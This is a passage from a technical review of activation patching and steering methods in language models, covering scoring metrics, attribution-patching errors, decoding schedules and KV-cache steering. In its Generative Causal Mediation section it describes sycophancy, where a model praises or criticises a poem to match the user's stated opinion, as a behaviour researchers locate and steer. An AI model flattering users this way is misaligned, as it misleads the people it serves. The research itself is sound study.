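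As with the logit difference, a patch that only does damage can score well (0.5 in this example, if both answers become equally improbable), so the two values of S are worth reporting separately. The ratio also becomes unstable when the two unpatched margins are close. Niu and colleagues reduce this risk by using only pairs in which both models answer both charts correctly, but their results then apply only to successful readings. When the axis scale was changed, Qwen answered both versions correctly in 72 per cent of cases.

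If there is no second answer to compare with, the experimenter can measure how much the patch changes the model's predictions in general. Sun describes two ways to do this, both based on the Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence, which is 0 when two probability distributions are the same and grows as they differ. Next-token patching takes a fixed text, measures the divergence between the unpatched and patched predictions at each position, and adds up the results. Joint-token patching compares the probabilities of whole texts, which comes to

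joint score = E[ Σ KL(unpatched prediction at t ‖ patched prediction at t) ]

where E averages over texts that the unpatched model would write. An exact calculation has to consider every possible text. With a vocabulary of 50,000 tokens, there are 50,000 possible first tokens and 2.5 billion possible pairs, so in practice one would sample some texts and average over those.

Both scores show that a patch changed the predictions but not how it changed them. A patch that turns praise into criticism and one that turns it into gibberish can get the same score. The joint score also uses only texts from the unpatched model, so it is better at measuring the loss of the old behaviour than the appearance of a new one.

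### Sums, means and length

Log-probabilities are measured in nats when the logarithm is natural, and a gain of 2 nats makes a token about 7.4 times as probable. If a patch has this effect on one token in a text of 100 and changes nothing else, S rises by 2. The mean per token rises by only 0.02. The table compares this patch with two others:

| Effect of the patch | Change in sum | Change in mean | Largest change at one token |
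|---|---|---|---|
| +2 on one token of 100 | 2 | 0.02 | 2 |
| +0.02 on each of 100 tokens | 2 | 0.02 | 0.02 |
| +2 on one token of 10 | 2 | 0.2 | 2 |

The first two patches have the same sum and the same mean, although one might insert the word "not" and the other might make the whole text slightly more formal. The mean also makes the last patch look ten times as strong as the first, although both do the same thing to one token. A plot of the change at each token would show these differences without any extra runs.

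Texts of different lengths are harder to compare. If a model gives every token an average log-probability of −0.5, a 20-token answer has S = −10 and a 100-token answer has S = −50. The short answer scores 40 nats higher only because it is shorter. The extreme case is when one answer is the beginning of the other, as with "5" and "50". If the digits are separate tokens and the score leaves out the marker that ends an answer, "5" can never be less probable than "50", because every text that begins with "50" also begins with "5".

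Taking the mean removes this bias, but predictable filler then raises the score. Adding 20 tokens at −0.05 each to the 20-token answer raises its mean from −0.5 to −0.275, though the answer is no more likely. One unusual word can also pull down the average for a whole response, as *Confidence-Based Response Abstinence* (2025) points out. Nine tokens at −0.1 and a rare surname at −6 have a mean of −0.69, compared with −0.1 without the surname.

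The restoration ratio reduces the problem by comparing the same two answers in every run, which cancels any advantage that length gives in all the runs. But the effect of a patch can also depend on length. Suppose a patch damages the model slightly and lowers the log-probability of every token by 0.05 nats. The 20-token answer loses 1 nat and the 100-token answer loses 5, so the margin moves 4 nats towards the short answer. Refusals are often shorter than helpful answers, so in a study of refusal, a patch that only makes the model worse at writing would look like one that makes it refuse.

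Cutting both answers to the same number of tokens removes most of this effect, though the longer answer then loses its ending. One can also score an unrelated text of the same length as the longer answer. If the patch lowers the unrelated text's probability by as much as the longer answer's, the shift in the margin probably comes from general damage.

### Texts the patched model would not write

Under teacher forcing, one text can score higher than another even if the model would almost never produce it. Wang and Veitch (2025), in *Does Editing Provide Evidence for Localization?*, warn that a model can assign more probability to a truthful answer than to an untruthful one and still write neither. This can happen when the experimenter takes both answers from a dataset, because the model might phrase its own answer quite differently.

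Suppose a patch raises S for the truthful answer from −90 to −80 while S for the untruthful one stays at −85. The truthful answer was about 150 times less probable than the untruthful one and is now about 150 times more probable. But if answers of the same length generated by the patched model typically have S = −20, both reference texts are far less probable than the model's own output. Any particular long text is improbable, so a low S is a concern only if it is well below what is typical for the model's own answers of that length. Sampling a few answers from the patched model is enough to check this.

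Teacher forcing also makes later tokens easier to predict, because the model is given the earlier part of the reference answer. If that answer is in verse, for example, even an unpatched model will predict a third rhyming line after being given two, so the patch has little left to change. In free generation, the patched model would have to produce the first line by itself. The first few tokens may therefore contain most of the useful evidence, and averaging over 128 tokens dilutes it.

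### Judging what the model writes

Free generation avoids the reference text, but the output still has to be judged. For mathematics, a program can compare the final answer with the exact solution. For style or tone, another language model usually judges the output. The judgment is often a yes or no, which hides small effects. A patch may raise the probability of refusing from 2 to 20 per cent without changing the most probable text, and with sampling, one output per patch is too noisy to show the difference.

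Automatic checks also differ in what they measure. Some earlier studies detected refusals by searching for phrases such as "I'm sorry" or "As an AI". In *Activation Steering via Generative Causal Mediation*, Sankaranarayanan, Zur and colleagues (2026) object that this confuses the style of a refusal with the act of refusing. They instead use Llama-3.1-70B-Instruct as a judge to rate whether the response has the intended property, from 1 to 5, and its relevance and fluency, each from 0 to 2. A response succeeds only if it gets the top rating on all three, so text that the intervention has broken should fail.

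They compared the judge with one human annotator on about 200 examples per question. The two agreed on 95.5 per cent of the ratings for verse, but only 82.4 per cent for fluency and for reduced flattery. The criterion for refusal is also rather loose: whether the new response shows more hesitation than the old one. A response that hesitates and then complies could pass, and some of their responses did hesitate before answering.

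### Generative Causal Mediation

Sankaranarayanan and colleagues developed Generative Causal Mediation (GCM) to find attention heads that control properties spread over a whole response. They use teacher-forced scores to choose the heads and free generation to test the choice.

The experiment starts with pairs of prompts that differ at one token. One prompt contains a haiku followed by "I love this haiku. Critique it for me." In the other, "love" becomes "hate". The model tends to praise the poem after the first prompt and criticize it after the second. The experimenters generate a response of about 128 tokens to each prompt, without random sampling, and save both. Because the model under study wrote both responses, each is on-policy for its own prompt but not for the other.

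Call the prompts p_o and p_c, for original and contrast, and their responses r_o and r_c. The indirect effect of a head Z is the change in the model's preference between the two responses when Z takes its value from the contrast prompt and the rest of the input stays the same. In terms of the score S, now written with the prompt it depends on, this is

IE(Z) = [S(r_c | p_o, Z ← z_c) − S(r_o | p_o, Z ← z_c)] − [S(r_c | p_o) − S(r_o | p_o)]

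where z_c is the head's value on the contrast prompt. Suppose that after "love", the praise has S = −60 and the criticism −95, a margin of −35. With one head patched, the values are −61 and −94, so the margin is −33 and the indirect effect is 2. The model would still write praise, and a judge of free generation would see no change. The teacher-forced score can nevertheless rank this head above one with an effect of 0.1.

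The experimenters rank the heads by their effects over 50 pairs per task. Besides exact activation patching, they try attribution patching and a variant that knocks heads out. They then steer the highest-ranked heads, which means changing their activations while the model generates, and judge the text. There are three tasks:

- For refusal, they wrote pairs of requests by hand, one of which the model answers and the other it declines.
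- For sycophancy, or flattering the user, they used the haiku prompts.
- For verse, they combined open questions with the instruction "Respond in verse" or "Respond in prose".

The models are SOLAR-10.7B, OLMo-2-13B and Qwen1.5-14B-Chat. The first of the three steering methods, difference-in-means steering, adds the average difference between the heads' activations on the two kinds of prompt. Mean steering overwrites the activations with a scaled average from the contrast prompts. ReFT trains a small edit that makes the contrast response more likely.

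For comparison, they also choose heads at random or with probes, which are simple classifiers that try to tell the two behaviours apart from a head's activation. The table gives some of the success rates, averaged over 120 combinations of steering strength and number of heads:

| Model, task and steering method | Better of the two patching methods | Probe | Random heads |
|---|---|---|---|
| SOLAR, verse, difference in means | 0.46 | 0.15 | 0.13 |
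| SOLAR, sycophancy, difference in means | 0.79 | 0.71 | 0.60 |
| OLMo, refusal, difference in means | 0.55 | 0.58 | 0.28 |
| Qwen, verse, difference in means | 0.30 | 0.17 | 0.17 |
| Qwen, verse, mean steering | 0.20 | 0.45 | 0.10 |
| SOLAR, verse, mean steering | 0.13 | 0.33 | 0.05 |
| Average over all models, tasks and methods | 0.40 | 0.34 | 0.27 |

Patching is better than probing on average, but for verse in Qwen the winner depends on the steering method, even though the model, task and head rankings are the same. If steering success measured how well a method had found the heads responsible for verse, the order should not reverse. The order may reverse because mean steering overwrites everything a head does, so it works badly on heads that the model also needs for other purposes.

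The averages also combine good settings with poor ones. In Qwen, mean steering for verse succeeded 98 per cent of the time at its best setting, which used 7 per cent of the heads, selected by attribution patching. The score of 0.20 therefore means that few settings worked well, and the probe's advantage is that it needs less tuning. The 98 per cent is optimistic because the experimenters chose the best of many settings on the same data. On new prompts from the same domains, success ranged from 10 to 30 per cent for sycophancy and from 20 to 80 per cent for verse.

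Steering every head often worked about as well as steering the selected ones, although it sometimes made responses less fluent or relevant. For sycophancy, steering even a random 3 per cent of heads could succeed on 100 per cent of the original prompts. So although GCM is useful for choosing a small set of heads to steer, its success doesn't show that the behaviour depends only on those heads.

### Does successful steering confirm a location?

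In *Does Localization Inform Editing?*, Hase, Bansal and colleagues (2023) gave an early warning against treating steering or editing as the final test of a patching result. Researchers often do this because the location seems confirmed if intervening on the component found by patching changes the behaviour. The paper used causal tracing to find where GPT-J stores each of 652 facts, then tried to replace the facts by editing the weights of a single MLP layer.

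Meng and colleagues introduced the editing method, ROME, in the same work that made causal tracing popular. If tracing shows where to edit, edits should succeed more often at layers with stronger tracing effects. At layer 6, the usual choice for this model, the correlation between tracing effect and edit success was slightly negative, at −0.13, and at most other layers it was near zero. Layer choice alone explained 94.7 per cent of the variation in success, and adding the tracing effect raised this to 94.8 per cent.

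On average, the edits achieved 99 per cent of the possible increase in the new answer's probability at layer 6 and over 96 per cent at every other tested layer except the last. A successful edit at layer 6 is thus weak evidence that the fact was stored there, because an edit at layer 17 would probably have worked too. Tracing could still be right about the location, since new information inserted at one layer may override old information stored at another.

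Wang and Veitch found the same problem in steering Alpaca-7B towards truthful answers. Probes had selected 16 of the model's 1,024 attention heads. With a simple steering vector for each head, these 16 did far better than random sets of 16, which looks like good evidence that truthfulness is located there. But when they used training to find the best possible edit for each set, the selected heads did about as well as fine-tuning the whole model, and random sets were often just as good. They also trained edits for 24 random heads one at a time, and five of these edits were as effective as full fine-tuning.

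One possible reason is that every head adds its output to the same residual stream, so a trained edit can use many different heads to deliver a signal to the same later layers. The GCM results fit a similar pattern, in which an intervention's success depends less on its location the more the intervention is optimized. At least one GCM variant beat a baseline in 94 per cent of comparisons with difference-in-means steering, but in 44 per cent with ReFT, which trains the edit.

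A component can also matter without being a good place to steer. In the study of sign errors, the models chose the sign late in the network in all ten combinations of five models and two tasks. Subtracting a "sign direction" from the residual stream corrected 13 of 14 new errors in Llama-3.3-70B on one task, but only 4 per cent in one combination with Phi-4, although Phi-4's sign decision was as easy to locate as the others'. Agarwal and colleagues attribute this to redundancy, because about 15 layers of Phi-4 contribute to the sign and the chosen sign leads the alternative by a median of 17.8 logits. With that lead, an intervention that shifts the difference by 5 logits would leave the written sign unchanged.

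When the main goal is control, trying a weak version of the intervention is more informative than locating the behaviour first. *Predictive Memory Localization* (2026) tested what predicts whether an intervention will change a model's answer selectively. Localization scores added little to the prediction. The response to a weak intervention predicted the effects of other strengths fairly well, scoring 0.80 to 0.83 on a scale where guessing gives 0.5 and perfect ranking gives 1.

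Steering can still support a claim about location if the experimenter also steers random sets of the same number of heads, at the same strengths and with the same amount of training, and reports how many of these sets work as well as the chosen heads. The evidence is good if almost none do.

### Attribution patching and its errors

The choice of score also determines how much computation the experiment takes. With 50 prompt pairs and two responses per pair, testing every head in a 1,024-head model with a teacher-forced score takes 1,024 × 50 × 2 = 102,400 forward passes. With free generation, the experimenter might sample 20 responses of 128 tokens for each head and prompt pair, which requires about a million responses and 131 million decoding steps, not counting the computation needed to judge them.

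Attribution patching, the gradient-based estimate that Nanda introduced in *Attribution Patching*, avoids most of this work. One backward pass gives the gradients for all the heads, so the 50 pairs need a few hundred passes in total. It works for S(a), which changes smoothly with the activations, but not directly for free generation, because neither the choice of a token nor a judge's verdict has a useful gradient.

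Attribution patching assumes that the score changes linearly, so it fails where the score curves. Suppose a head divides its attention between two tokens, and the weight on one of them is 1 / (1 + e^−z). In the recipient run z is 6, and the patch changes it to −2. The weight falls from 0.998 to 0.119, a change of −0.88. But the curve is almost flat at z = 6, with a slope of 0.0025, so attribution patching estimates a change of −8 × 0.0025 = −0.02, which makes an important component look irrelevant.

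*AtP* (2024) identifies such saturated attention as a cause of false negatives and corrects for it by recomputing the attention weights exactly and using the gradient only after that step. *When Attribution Patching Lies* (Zhang and Wang, 2026) argues that the main source of error is how the rest of the network responds to the patch, which local corrections like this one miss. In its measurements, the curvature of the whole network was 2 to 66 times the curvature at the patched component, and the two were almost uncorrelated.

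Their correction adds the next term of the Taylor series:

corrected effect = g·δ + ½ δᵀHδ

Here δ is the change in the activation, g is the gradient, and H is the matrix of second derivatives, which describes how the gradient changes. The program can compute the product Hδ with one more backward pass, without computing the whole matrix. For large patches, the method can also divide the change into several steps and recompute both terms at each one. In the attention example, the single correction improves the estimate only from −0.02 to −0.10. Five steps give −0.92, close to the true −0.88.

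The table shows the error for the five heads with the largest true effects, as a percentage of the range of true effects. The names task is the one with John and Mary.

| Model and task | Attribution patching | Single correction | Five steps |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-2, names | 18.1 | 12.0 | 3.0 |
| Llama-3.1-8B, names | 19.8 | 8.4 | 3.5 |
| Llama-3.1-8B, facts | 53.2 | 50.5 | 48.7 |
| Pythia-410M, names | 22.3 | 47.5 | 18.0 |

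On the names task, five steps remove most of the error in GPT-2 and Llama. On facts, the correction hardly helps, and in Pythia a single correction overshoots and more than doubles the error. The errors can also change which heads an experimenter finds. One GPT-2 head that detects repeated names had the seventh-largest true effect, but attribution patching ranked it 27th, and the correction moved it up to 12th.

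Zhang and Wang also use the size of the second term relative to the first as a warning sign. In Pythia-410M, a threshold of 0.3 flagged 89 per cent of the estimates that were wrong by more than half. In total it flagged 40 per cent of all components, and about two thirds of these were false alarms.

The correction removes much of attribution patching's speed advantage. By their count, a single correction takes two backward passes per head and prompt, and five steps take ten. Patching the head directly takes one forward pass and gives the exact effect, so direct patching seems better for a short list of suspicious heads.

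Zhang, Zheng and Wang (2026), in *Correcting Attribution Patching with a Few Exact Measurements*, use such direct measurements to correct attribution patching's estimates. Within one prompt, many components' estimates are wrong in the same direction. Their method, Guided-AP, measures the exact effect of patching a small sample of components, then shifts the estimates for the other components by the sample's median error. If the sampled estimates are too low by 0.1, 0.2 and 0.3, it adds 0.2 to the rest. In Gemma-2-9B, this reduced the average error by 17 to 26 per cent compared with using the same computing time to check the largest estimates.

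Errors also recur from prompt to prompt. Learning each head's typical error from earlier prompts cut the error of average effects on factual completion by 75 to 79 per cent. Within a few thousand prompts, this correction is projected to save as much compute as its measurements took, but GCM has only 50 pairs per task.

These tests all score a choice between single tokens, and Zhang and Wang leave changes to several tokens for future work. In a sum over 100 tokens, errors would accumulate if they were in the same direction and partly cancel if they were in opposite directions. GCM offers some indirect evidence that attribution patching is adequate for long responses. The average success rate for steering was 0.40 whether the heads were chosen by attribution patching or by exact patching. But random heads reached 0.27, so that comparison could easily miss errors in the ranking of individual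 heads.

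## Patching once, or at every decoding step

When a model generates 300 tokens, the experimenter has to decide whether to patch one forward pass, some of them, or all of them.

Most evidence on repeated intervention comes from steering, which changes a state in a different way. Patching replaces the state h with a saved state d, whereas steering adds a vector s, scaled by a strength α:

patching: h → d

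steering: h → h + αs

Steering adds a vector to the residual stream and keeps what the lower layers computed at that position, while patching replaces it. A model can therefore still write sentences if the experimenter adds the same vector at every step. If the experimenter instead patches in the same saved state at every step, the upper layers never receive the newest word. Results from steering carry over to patching mainly for effects the two share, such as the effect of altered cache entries on later tokens.

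### Four schedules

Suppose the experimenter changes the residual stream after layer 10 of a 32-layer model. At the changed position, layers 1 to 10 have already stored their normal keys and values, and layers 11 to 32 store altered ones. The schedule determines how many positions this affects:

| Schedule | States that the experimenter changes | Altered cache entries | What a later token reads |
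|---|---|---|---|
| Prefill only | Chosen prompt positions, once | Those positions and, through attention, later prompt positions | An altered prompt and the text written since |
| One decoding step | The newest token at step t | That token | One altered token among normal ones |
| Selected tokens | Each token that meets a rule, such as ending a paragraph | The selected tokens | A mixture that depends on how often the rule applies |
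| Every step | The newest token, each time | All generated tokens | A normal prompt and altered entries for everything since |

In all four cases, later tokens attend to the altered entries, so their own keys and values in the upper layers change somewhat too.

Mehrafarin and colleagues patched a single state, at the last prompt position, during prefill only. Akarlar patched the newest token in one decoding step and then let the model continue.

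### A hook left on during decoding

In a decoding step, the hook receives a tensor with only one position, the newest token. Code that worked during prefill can then do one of three things:

- If it writes to position 14, it stops with an error, because there is no position 14.
- If it writes to the last position, it puts the saved state of the last prompt token on every new token.
- If it copies as many positions as the saved and current tensors have in common, it copies one, and every new token receives the state of the first prompt token.

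Only the first mistake is obvious, because code with the others runs normally and produces text. If the hook writes a saved state to the last position after the final layer, every step has the same logits, and a model that always takes the most probable token writes "Paris Paris Paris" until it reaches the length limit. If the hook is at a lower layer, the text may vary for longer, because the layers above it still read a growing cache. An experimenter could mistake the broken text for evidence that the patched component is essential for fluent writing.

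*When Built-in Thinking Helps and Hurts* avoids this by checking the length of the input and skipping one-token inputs. This guard works in the study's software, but counting absolute positions is safer because the guard can fail elsewhere. Some programs split a long prompt into chunks, and the hook would then copy the states from the start of the prompt into every chunk. Others check several proposed tokens in one decoding step, and the hook would patch those tokens as if they were a prompt.

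Without a cache, the hook has to run at every step to keep the patch in place. If it always patches the same prompt positions, the result is the same as a prefill-only patch with a cache. If it patches the last position, the patch moves to the newest token at each step.

The same study illustrates another error, which a guard can't prevent. It compares Qwen3 models with thinking mode on and off, using cases where the answer obeys an instruction in only one mode. The experiment copies one layer's attention or MLP output from the successful run into the failed run at every position the two prompts share, then has the model generate a new answer of up to 4,096 tokens. But the prompts differ only in an empty thinking block at the end of one. Because of causal masking, the states before that block are the same in both runs, apart from rounding, so the patch should have no effect.

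Yet on average, 14 to 58 per cent of the failed answers passed after patching, depending on the model and the type of instruction. The rates for attention and MLP outputs differed by at most 1.2 percentage points and varied little with depth. The study concludes that the prompt states often contain what the model needs to follow instructions about exact form, such as avoiding commas. More likely, tiny rounding differences changed a word somewhere in a long answer and the rest of the text then diverged. Copying the failed run's own states back into it, with the same code, would measure how often this happens.

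### Donor states that no longer fit the text

A saved state reflects the text that the donor run had processed. In the landmark example, suppose the donor run continues "Paris. It opened in 1889" and the patched run continues "Paris. The Romans built it". If the experimenter patches every step with the donor's states in order, the state at "opened" replaces the state at "Romans". The text and the lower layers' cache entries then reflect "Romans", while the upper layers' entries come from a sentence about an opening. The donor's states stop matching the patched run's text at the first word that differs, and each further difference makes the mismatch worse.

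Even a patch at one step can have this problem. In Akarlar's experiment, the donor and the recipient are two runs of the same prompt, one ending in a correct answer and the other in a false one. The runs start out identical, so the first patch that can change anything gives the recipient the state of a word it did not generate. In the lowest layers, this is almost the same as replacing the recipient's word with the donor's for one step. Akarlar tested all 28 layers at step 1 and then, at the best layer, steps 0 to 4. By step 4 the runs can differ in four words, so the donor state may reflect a different sentence.

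One of Akarlar's controls takes the donor state from another false run of the same prompt. Like a correct donor, this control inserts the state of a word from a different text, so it helps separate the effect of the mismatch from the effect of the donor being correct. But a correct donor may still work simply because its state encodes the right word.

A remedy is to compute a new donor state for every token, which takes two passes per decoding step:

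1. The donor run processes the donor prompt followed by the text that the patched run has written so far. The experimenter saves its state at the newest token.
2. The recipient run processes the same token after its own prompt, with the saved state in place of its own. The software chooses the next token from this run and appends it to both texts.

The runs keep separate caches, so the patch never enters the donor's cache. If the prompts differ in length, the two copies of each new token differ in position by a fixed amount. In the example, the donor state at "Romans" would now come from a run on "The Eiffel Tower is in Paris. The Romans". This is the parallel donor run described for corrupted prompts. It has the same weaknesses and roughly doubles the compute needed for generation.

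Two-pass decoding can't fix Akarlar's comparison. If the donor and recipient have the same prompt and are given the same text, their states are also the same. The method works only if the runs differ in something other than the generated text, such as their prompts or weights.

*Same Targets, Different Computation* (2026) compares a base model with a further-trained version of it, and avoids stale donors by stopping early. Both models start from the same prompt, and the program appends a token only while the most probable next token is the same for both. When the two first differ, the program discards the cache and recomputes the whole sequence. It runs the text through the lower layers of one model and passes their states at every position to the upper layers of either model, which compute their own keys and values from those states. This prevents old cache entries from affecting the result.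 However, the experiment covers only the choice of one token.

Fixed steering vectors and constants used for ablation do not become stale in the same way, because they don't belong to a particular continuation.

### The argument that interventions compound

Altered states stay in the cache, so repeated interventions might build up over a long answer. Belitsky, Kopiczko and colleagues (2025) give this as a reason to intervene only once in *KV Cache Steering for Controlling Frozen LLMs*. They take the keys and values at the last token of prompts whose worked examples include reasoning, subtract the keys and values of similar prompts whose examples give only answers, and average the differences. After prefill, they add the average to the cache at one token of a new prompt, in every layer.

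Prefill produces the probabilities for the first output token, so editing the cache afterward would normally be too late to affect that token. Belitsky and colleagues therefore add a neutral token, such as a line break, to the end of the prompt. The model processes this token with the edited cache, so the edit can affect the first output token.

They argue that the effects of ordinary steering carry into later layers and later tokens. When the experimenter repeats it at every step, small changes can add up until the text deteriorates, which they call oversteering. But cached entries stay fixed once the model has computed them, so editing them once should avoid this build-up.

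If the experimenter steers only one layer of a transformer, the effects of repeated additions can build up through the cache only above that layer. The layers up to that point never read an altered cache entry, so before each new addition, the state at the steered layer is exactly what an unsteered model would compute for the same text. Earlier additions can affect that state only by changing the text. Above the steered layer, each new token attends to altered entries and also carries its own added vector.

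Even a single cache edit can have effects that build up to some extent during decoding. The edited entries stay fixed, but every new token attends to them in every layer and stores part of the result in its own keys and values.

An invented example shows why the number of steered tokens matters. Suppose there are ten layers above the intervention, and each adds to every token's state one tenth of the average shift among the tokens it reads. If every token starts with a shift of 1, the shift grows to 1.1¹⁰, or about 2.6. If only one token in a hundred starts with that shift, the others end up with a shift of about 0.016. Because attention averages over tokens, once all the tokens the model reads are shifted, a longer text doesn't increase the effect. Real layers are not this simple, but a result for occasional steering need not hold for steering at every token.

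### What Belitsky and colleagues measured

Belitsky and colleagues measured accuracy, speed and sensitivity to the strength of the edit, but not how the effect of steering changes from token to token. Cache steering was more accurate than steering at every step in 19 of 24 combinations of six models and four benchmarks. But steering at every step seldom reduced accuracy much. Its largest loss compared with no intervention was 3.8 percentage points, and in Qwen2-0.5B it raised accuracy on GSM8K from 17.4 to 23.8 per cent.

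The two methods also differ in more than their schedule. Cache steering changes keys and values in all layers, while the other method adds a vector at a single layer, with a strength chosen from only three candidates. A fairer test of the argument would compare adding the same vector at the same layer once with adding it at every step.

Accuracy may not reflect all the damage, because on multiple-choice questions, when the program found no valid answer in the text, it forced the model to choose an option. Belitsky and colleagues report that meaningless text was especially common with steering at every step, and they discarded results that depended heavily on the forced choice. This suggests the method is unstable at some settings, but not that the damage grows from one token to the next.

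Cache steering can also be too strong. With Llama-3.2-1B on the ARC-Challenge science questions, accuracy was 53.7 per cent without steering, peaked at 55.0 per cent at a value strength of 6, and fell below 52 per cent at strengths above 8. The speed advantage is clearer. Cache steering takes about 10 milliseconds per token, the same as the unmodified model, compared with 15 for steering at every step.

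### A direct test of the cache

Vitenko (2026), in *VERS*, tested for build-up directly. The method shortens the reasoning of Qwen3 models by discouraging them from checking their work again and again. At each paragraph break, it changes the state to

h + α ‖h‖ N

where N is a fixed direction of length 1. With α = 1, the added vector is as long as the state itself. On GSM8K, this reduced the number of tokens that Qwen3-1.7B generated by 45.8 per cent and its accuracy by 0.82 percentage points.

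If repeated edits wore off or gradually broke the model, their effect should change over the course of an answer. In a test on 120 questions, Vitenko counted how many paragraphs opened with an expression of doubt such as "Wait":

| Paragraphs | No steering | Steering | Random vector of the same length |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1–5 | 16.0% | 0.0% | 16.2% |
| 6–10 | 41.8% | 0.4% | 40.2% |
| 21–30 | 41.6% | 0.5% | 43.0% |
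| 31–50 | 46.8% | 0.0% | 43.1% |

The effect did not fade. Paragraph length also stayed about the same, and repetition decreased over the steered answers.

Vitenko then ran 789 steered answers, 1.93 million tokens in total, through the model twice by teacher forcing, once with the hook and once without. The text was the same both times, so any difference in the tokens' probabilities had to come from the altered states. About 1 per cent of the tokens came directly after a steered break, and the hook typically made these 793 times as probable. The hook could affect the other tokens only through the cache. For these, the median ratio of the probability with the hook to the probability without it was 1.00, and 99.1 per cent of the ratios were between 0.8 and 1.2, while only 30 exceeded 10.

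This is good evidence that the edits worked mainly by changing the next word. The model had written the answers with steering on, so if altered cache entries had often led it to choose unlikely words, many of those words should have had high ratios. A comparison on 400 questions from the MATH benchmark supports the same reading. Steering saved 32.2 per cent of tokens, while blocking eight common words of doubt at the same places saved 24.8 per cent, although blocking doesn't alter any state directly.

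The test doesn't rule out build-up in general. Vitenko steered only about one token in a hundred, at layer 20 of 28, so few cache entries changed. Small effects could also fail to show up in the median. If every token became 0.4 per cent more probable, the median would still round to 1.00, but an average answer of about 2,450 tokens would become roughly 18,000 times as probable. Adding up the log ratios for each answer would show whether this happened.

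### Steering at every token, and loops

Evidence on steering at every token is mixed. Vitenko cites a 2026 study by Kang and colleagues in which it made the output incoherent after a few turns of conversation. Klerings, Brinkmann and colleagues had better results with short texts when they steered the tense of English sentences by adding a vector at the newest token in every decoding step (*Steering Language Models in Multi-Token Generation*, 2025).

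When any sentence was allowed, Llama-3.1-8B produced an intact sentence in the intended tense 94 per cent of the time at the best layer and strength, and Qwen-2.5-7B did so 96 per cent of the time. Klerings and colleagues also measured damage through perplexity, which rises as the average token becomes less probable, and found only a small increase in most settings. So constant steering need not damage each token, but damage has little time to accumulate in one sentence.

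Perplexity also doesn't detect changes of subject. When asked for a sentence, Llama wrote about a sunset over the ocean without steering, and about a 25-year-old vegetarian when steered towards the present tense. The steered sentence is fluent and has the right tense, but a patching score based on the original sentence would fall sharply.

Strong steering can cause loops. At α = 2, Vitenko's largest model (235 billion parameters) reached the token limit in 39 per cent of runs. Adding the reverse of N to the 1.7-billion-parameter model at α = 1 raised the share of runs that reached the limit from 0.75 per cent to 55 per cent. Much of the extra text in those runs was checking, with about 195 more paragraphs of doubt per answer, which is what the reversed direction should produce.

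A single intervention can also cause loops. When Belitsky and colleagues edited the cache once to make a small model state a strategy before its solution, half of the outputs kept repeating "Strategy:", which they attribute to too strong an edit. Wang, Yang and colleagues (2026), in *Rewriting or Reweighting?*, found internal features in 23 models that make repetition more frequent when strengthened. A steering vector that overlaps with such features could start a loop without its effect building up over decoding steps, and the repeated words might then be enough to sustain the loop. Rescoring the looped text without the hook would test this.

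### When a brief intervention is enough

An intervention at a single step can change a whole answer if it comes at the right time. He, Xiong and colleagues (2026), in *Triggering Chain-of-Thought via Latent Feature Interventions in Large Language Models*, strengthened one or a few features only at the first generation step. The prompts asked for an answer without reasoning, but the steered models often reasoned anyway:

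| Model and benchmark | Accuracy without steering | Accuracy with steering | Mean tokens without and with steering |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.1-8B, GSM8K | 24.5% | 73.3% | 17 and 83 |
| Llama-3.3-70B, GSM8K | 46.7% | 88.8% | 12 and 53 |
| Gemma-3-12B, GSM8K | 18.2% | 70.9% | 5 and 101 |
| Llama-3.1-8B, GPQA | 28.7% | 28.2% | 2 and 43 |

On GPQA, a set of difficult science questions, the answers became longer but no more accurate. Prompting Llama to reason step by step didn't help there either, so the intervention may well have worked the same way on both benchmarks.

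The first step probably matters so much because an answer that opens with a number can end there, while one that opens with a phrase such as "To find" needs an explanation. The intervention also leaves altered entries in the cache, so forcing the same first word in an unsteered run would show how much of the effect comes from the word alone. He and colleagues chose the features by their activity at the first step, because averaging over the whole answer worked less well. Their results therefore don't show that the first step is the best time to intervene for features in general.

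For tense, the right moment is later and more exact. In one example from Klerings and colleagues, Llama had to repeat the sentence "It is snowing." They tried to move it into the past tense by steering at different places:

| Where they added the vector | Output |
|---|---|
| All verb tokens in the prompt | It was snowing. |
| Only the last verb token in the prompt | It is snowing. |
| The last token of the prompt | It is snowing. |
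| The generated token before the verb | It was snowing. |
| The first generated verb token | It is snowing. |
| The newest token at every step | It was a day |

Steering at "It" worked because the state there produces the verb. Steering at "is" came too late to change it. Steering at every step also changed the verb, but the vector kept acting after "was", and the sentence lost its subject matter. Within the prompt, changing one verb token was not enough, possibly because the model could still infer the tense from the other verbs.

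This part of the study covers only two tenses and three sentences for each of two tasks, so it can't establish the best schedule, but it does show that a negative result can depend on timing. An experimenter who tested only the generated verb tokens would have concluded that the direction has no effect on tense, even though adding the same vector one token earlier changed the verb.

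## Separating the effect of hidden states from the effect of the text written

In the tense experiment, an added vector changed "is" to "was". Any later sentences could then have stayed in the past tense because of the altered cache or because the text now contained "was". The finished text looks the same in both cases, so an experimenter has to vary the text and the hidden states independently to separate the two causes.

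### Crossing the text with the hidden states

Suppose a patch at the last token of "The Colosseum is in" makes the model write "Paris." instead of "Rome.", and the experimenter wants to know why the model later gives a date that belongs to the Eiffel Tower. The model can process the "Paris." text and the "Rome." text, each with or without the patch, which gives four runs.

Simply moving the patched run's cache into the unpatched run would not separate the two routes, because that cache also includes the keys and values of the word "Paris". Instead, the experimenter teacher-forces each text twice, once with the hook on and once with it off. All four runs also need the same ending and the same score. Here the experimenter could append "It opened in" and measure the log-probability of "1889" minus that of "80", the year the Colosseum opened. With invented numbers, the scores are:

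| Text | Patch off | Patch on |
|---|---|---|
| "Rome." (from the unpatched run) | −4 | −3 |
| "Paris." (from the patched run) | 1 | 4 |

The patch raises the score by 8 in total, from −4 to 4. This total has three parts:

text effect = 1 − (−4) = 5

cache effect = −3 − (−4) = 1

interaction = 8 − 5 − 1 = 2

The text effect is what the new word does without the patch, and the cache effect is what the patch does when the text stays the same. The two effects interact because the patch adds 3 after "Paris." but only 1 after "Rome." If experimenters rescored only the patched run's text, as Vitenko did with steered answers, they would attribute three eighths of the total to the hidden states. If they tested only the unpatched run's text, they would attribute one eighth. Reporting all four scores avoids having to choose between these two estimates.

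For a patch after the last layer, the cache effect must be zero, which makes such a patch a useful test of the code.

Only the unpatched run on its own text is an ordinary run of the model. The patched run on its own text is what the experiment produces, but it contains a hidden state from another prompt. The other two runs combine a text with hidden states that would not normally have led to it. How unusual this combination is depends on the text. If the unpatched model gives "Paris" a probability of 5 per cent, about one in twenty sampled runs would produce "Paris." without a patch. The chance that the unpatched model would produce a patched answer of 200 tokens is usually negligible. Part of the interaction may then come from the conflict between the text and the hidden states. The experimenter can check how severe the conflict is by comparing the log-probability of each text in the two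 runs that process it.

### When both runs write the same words

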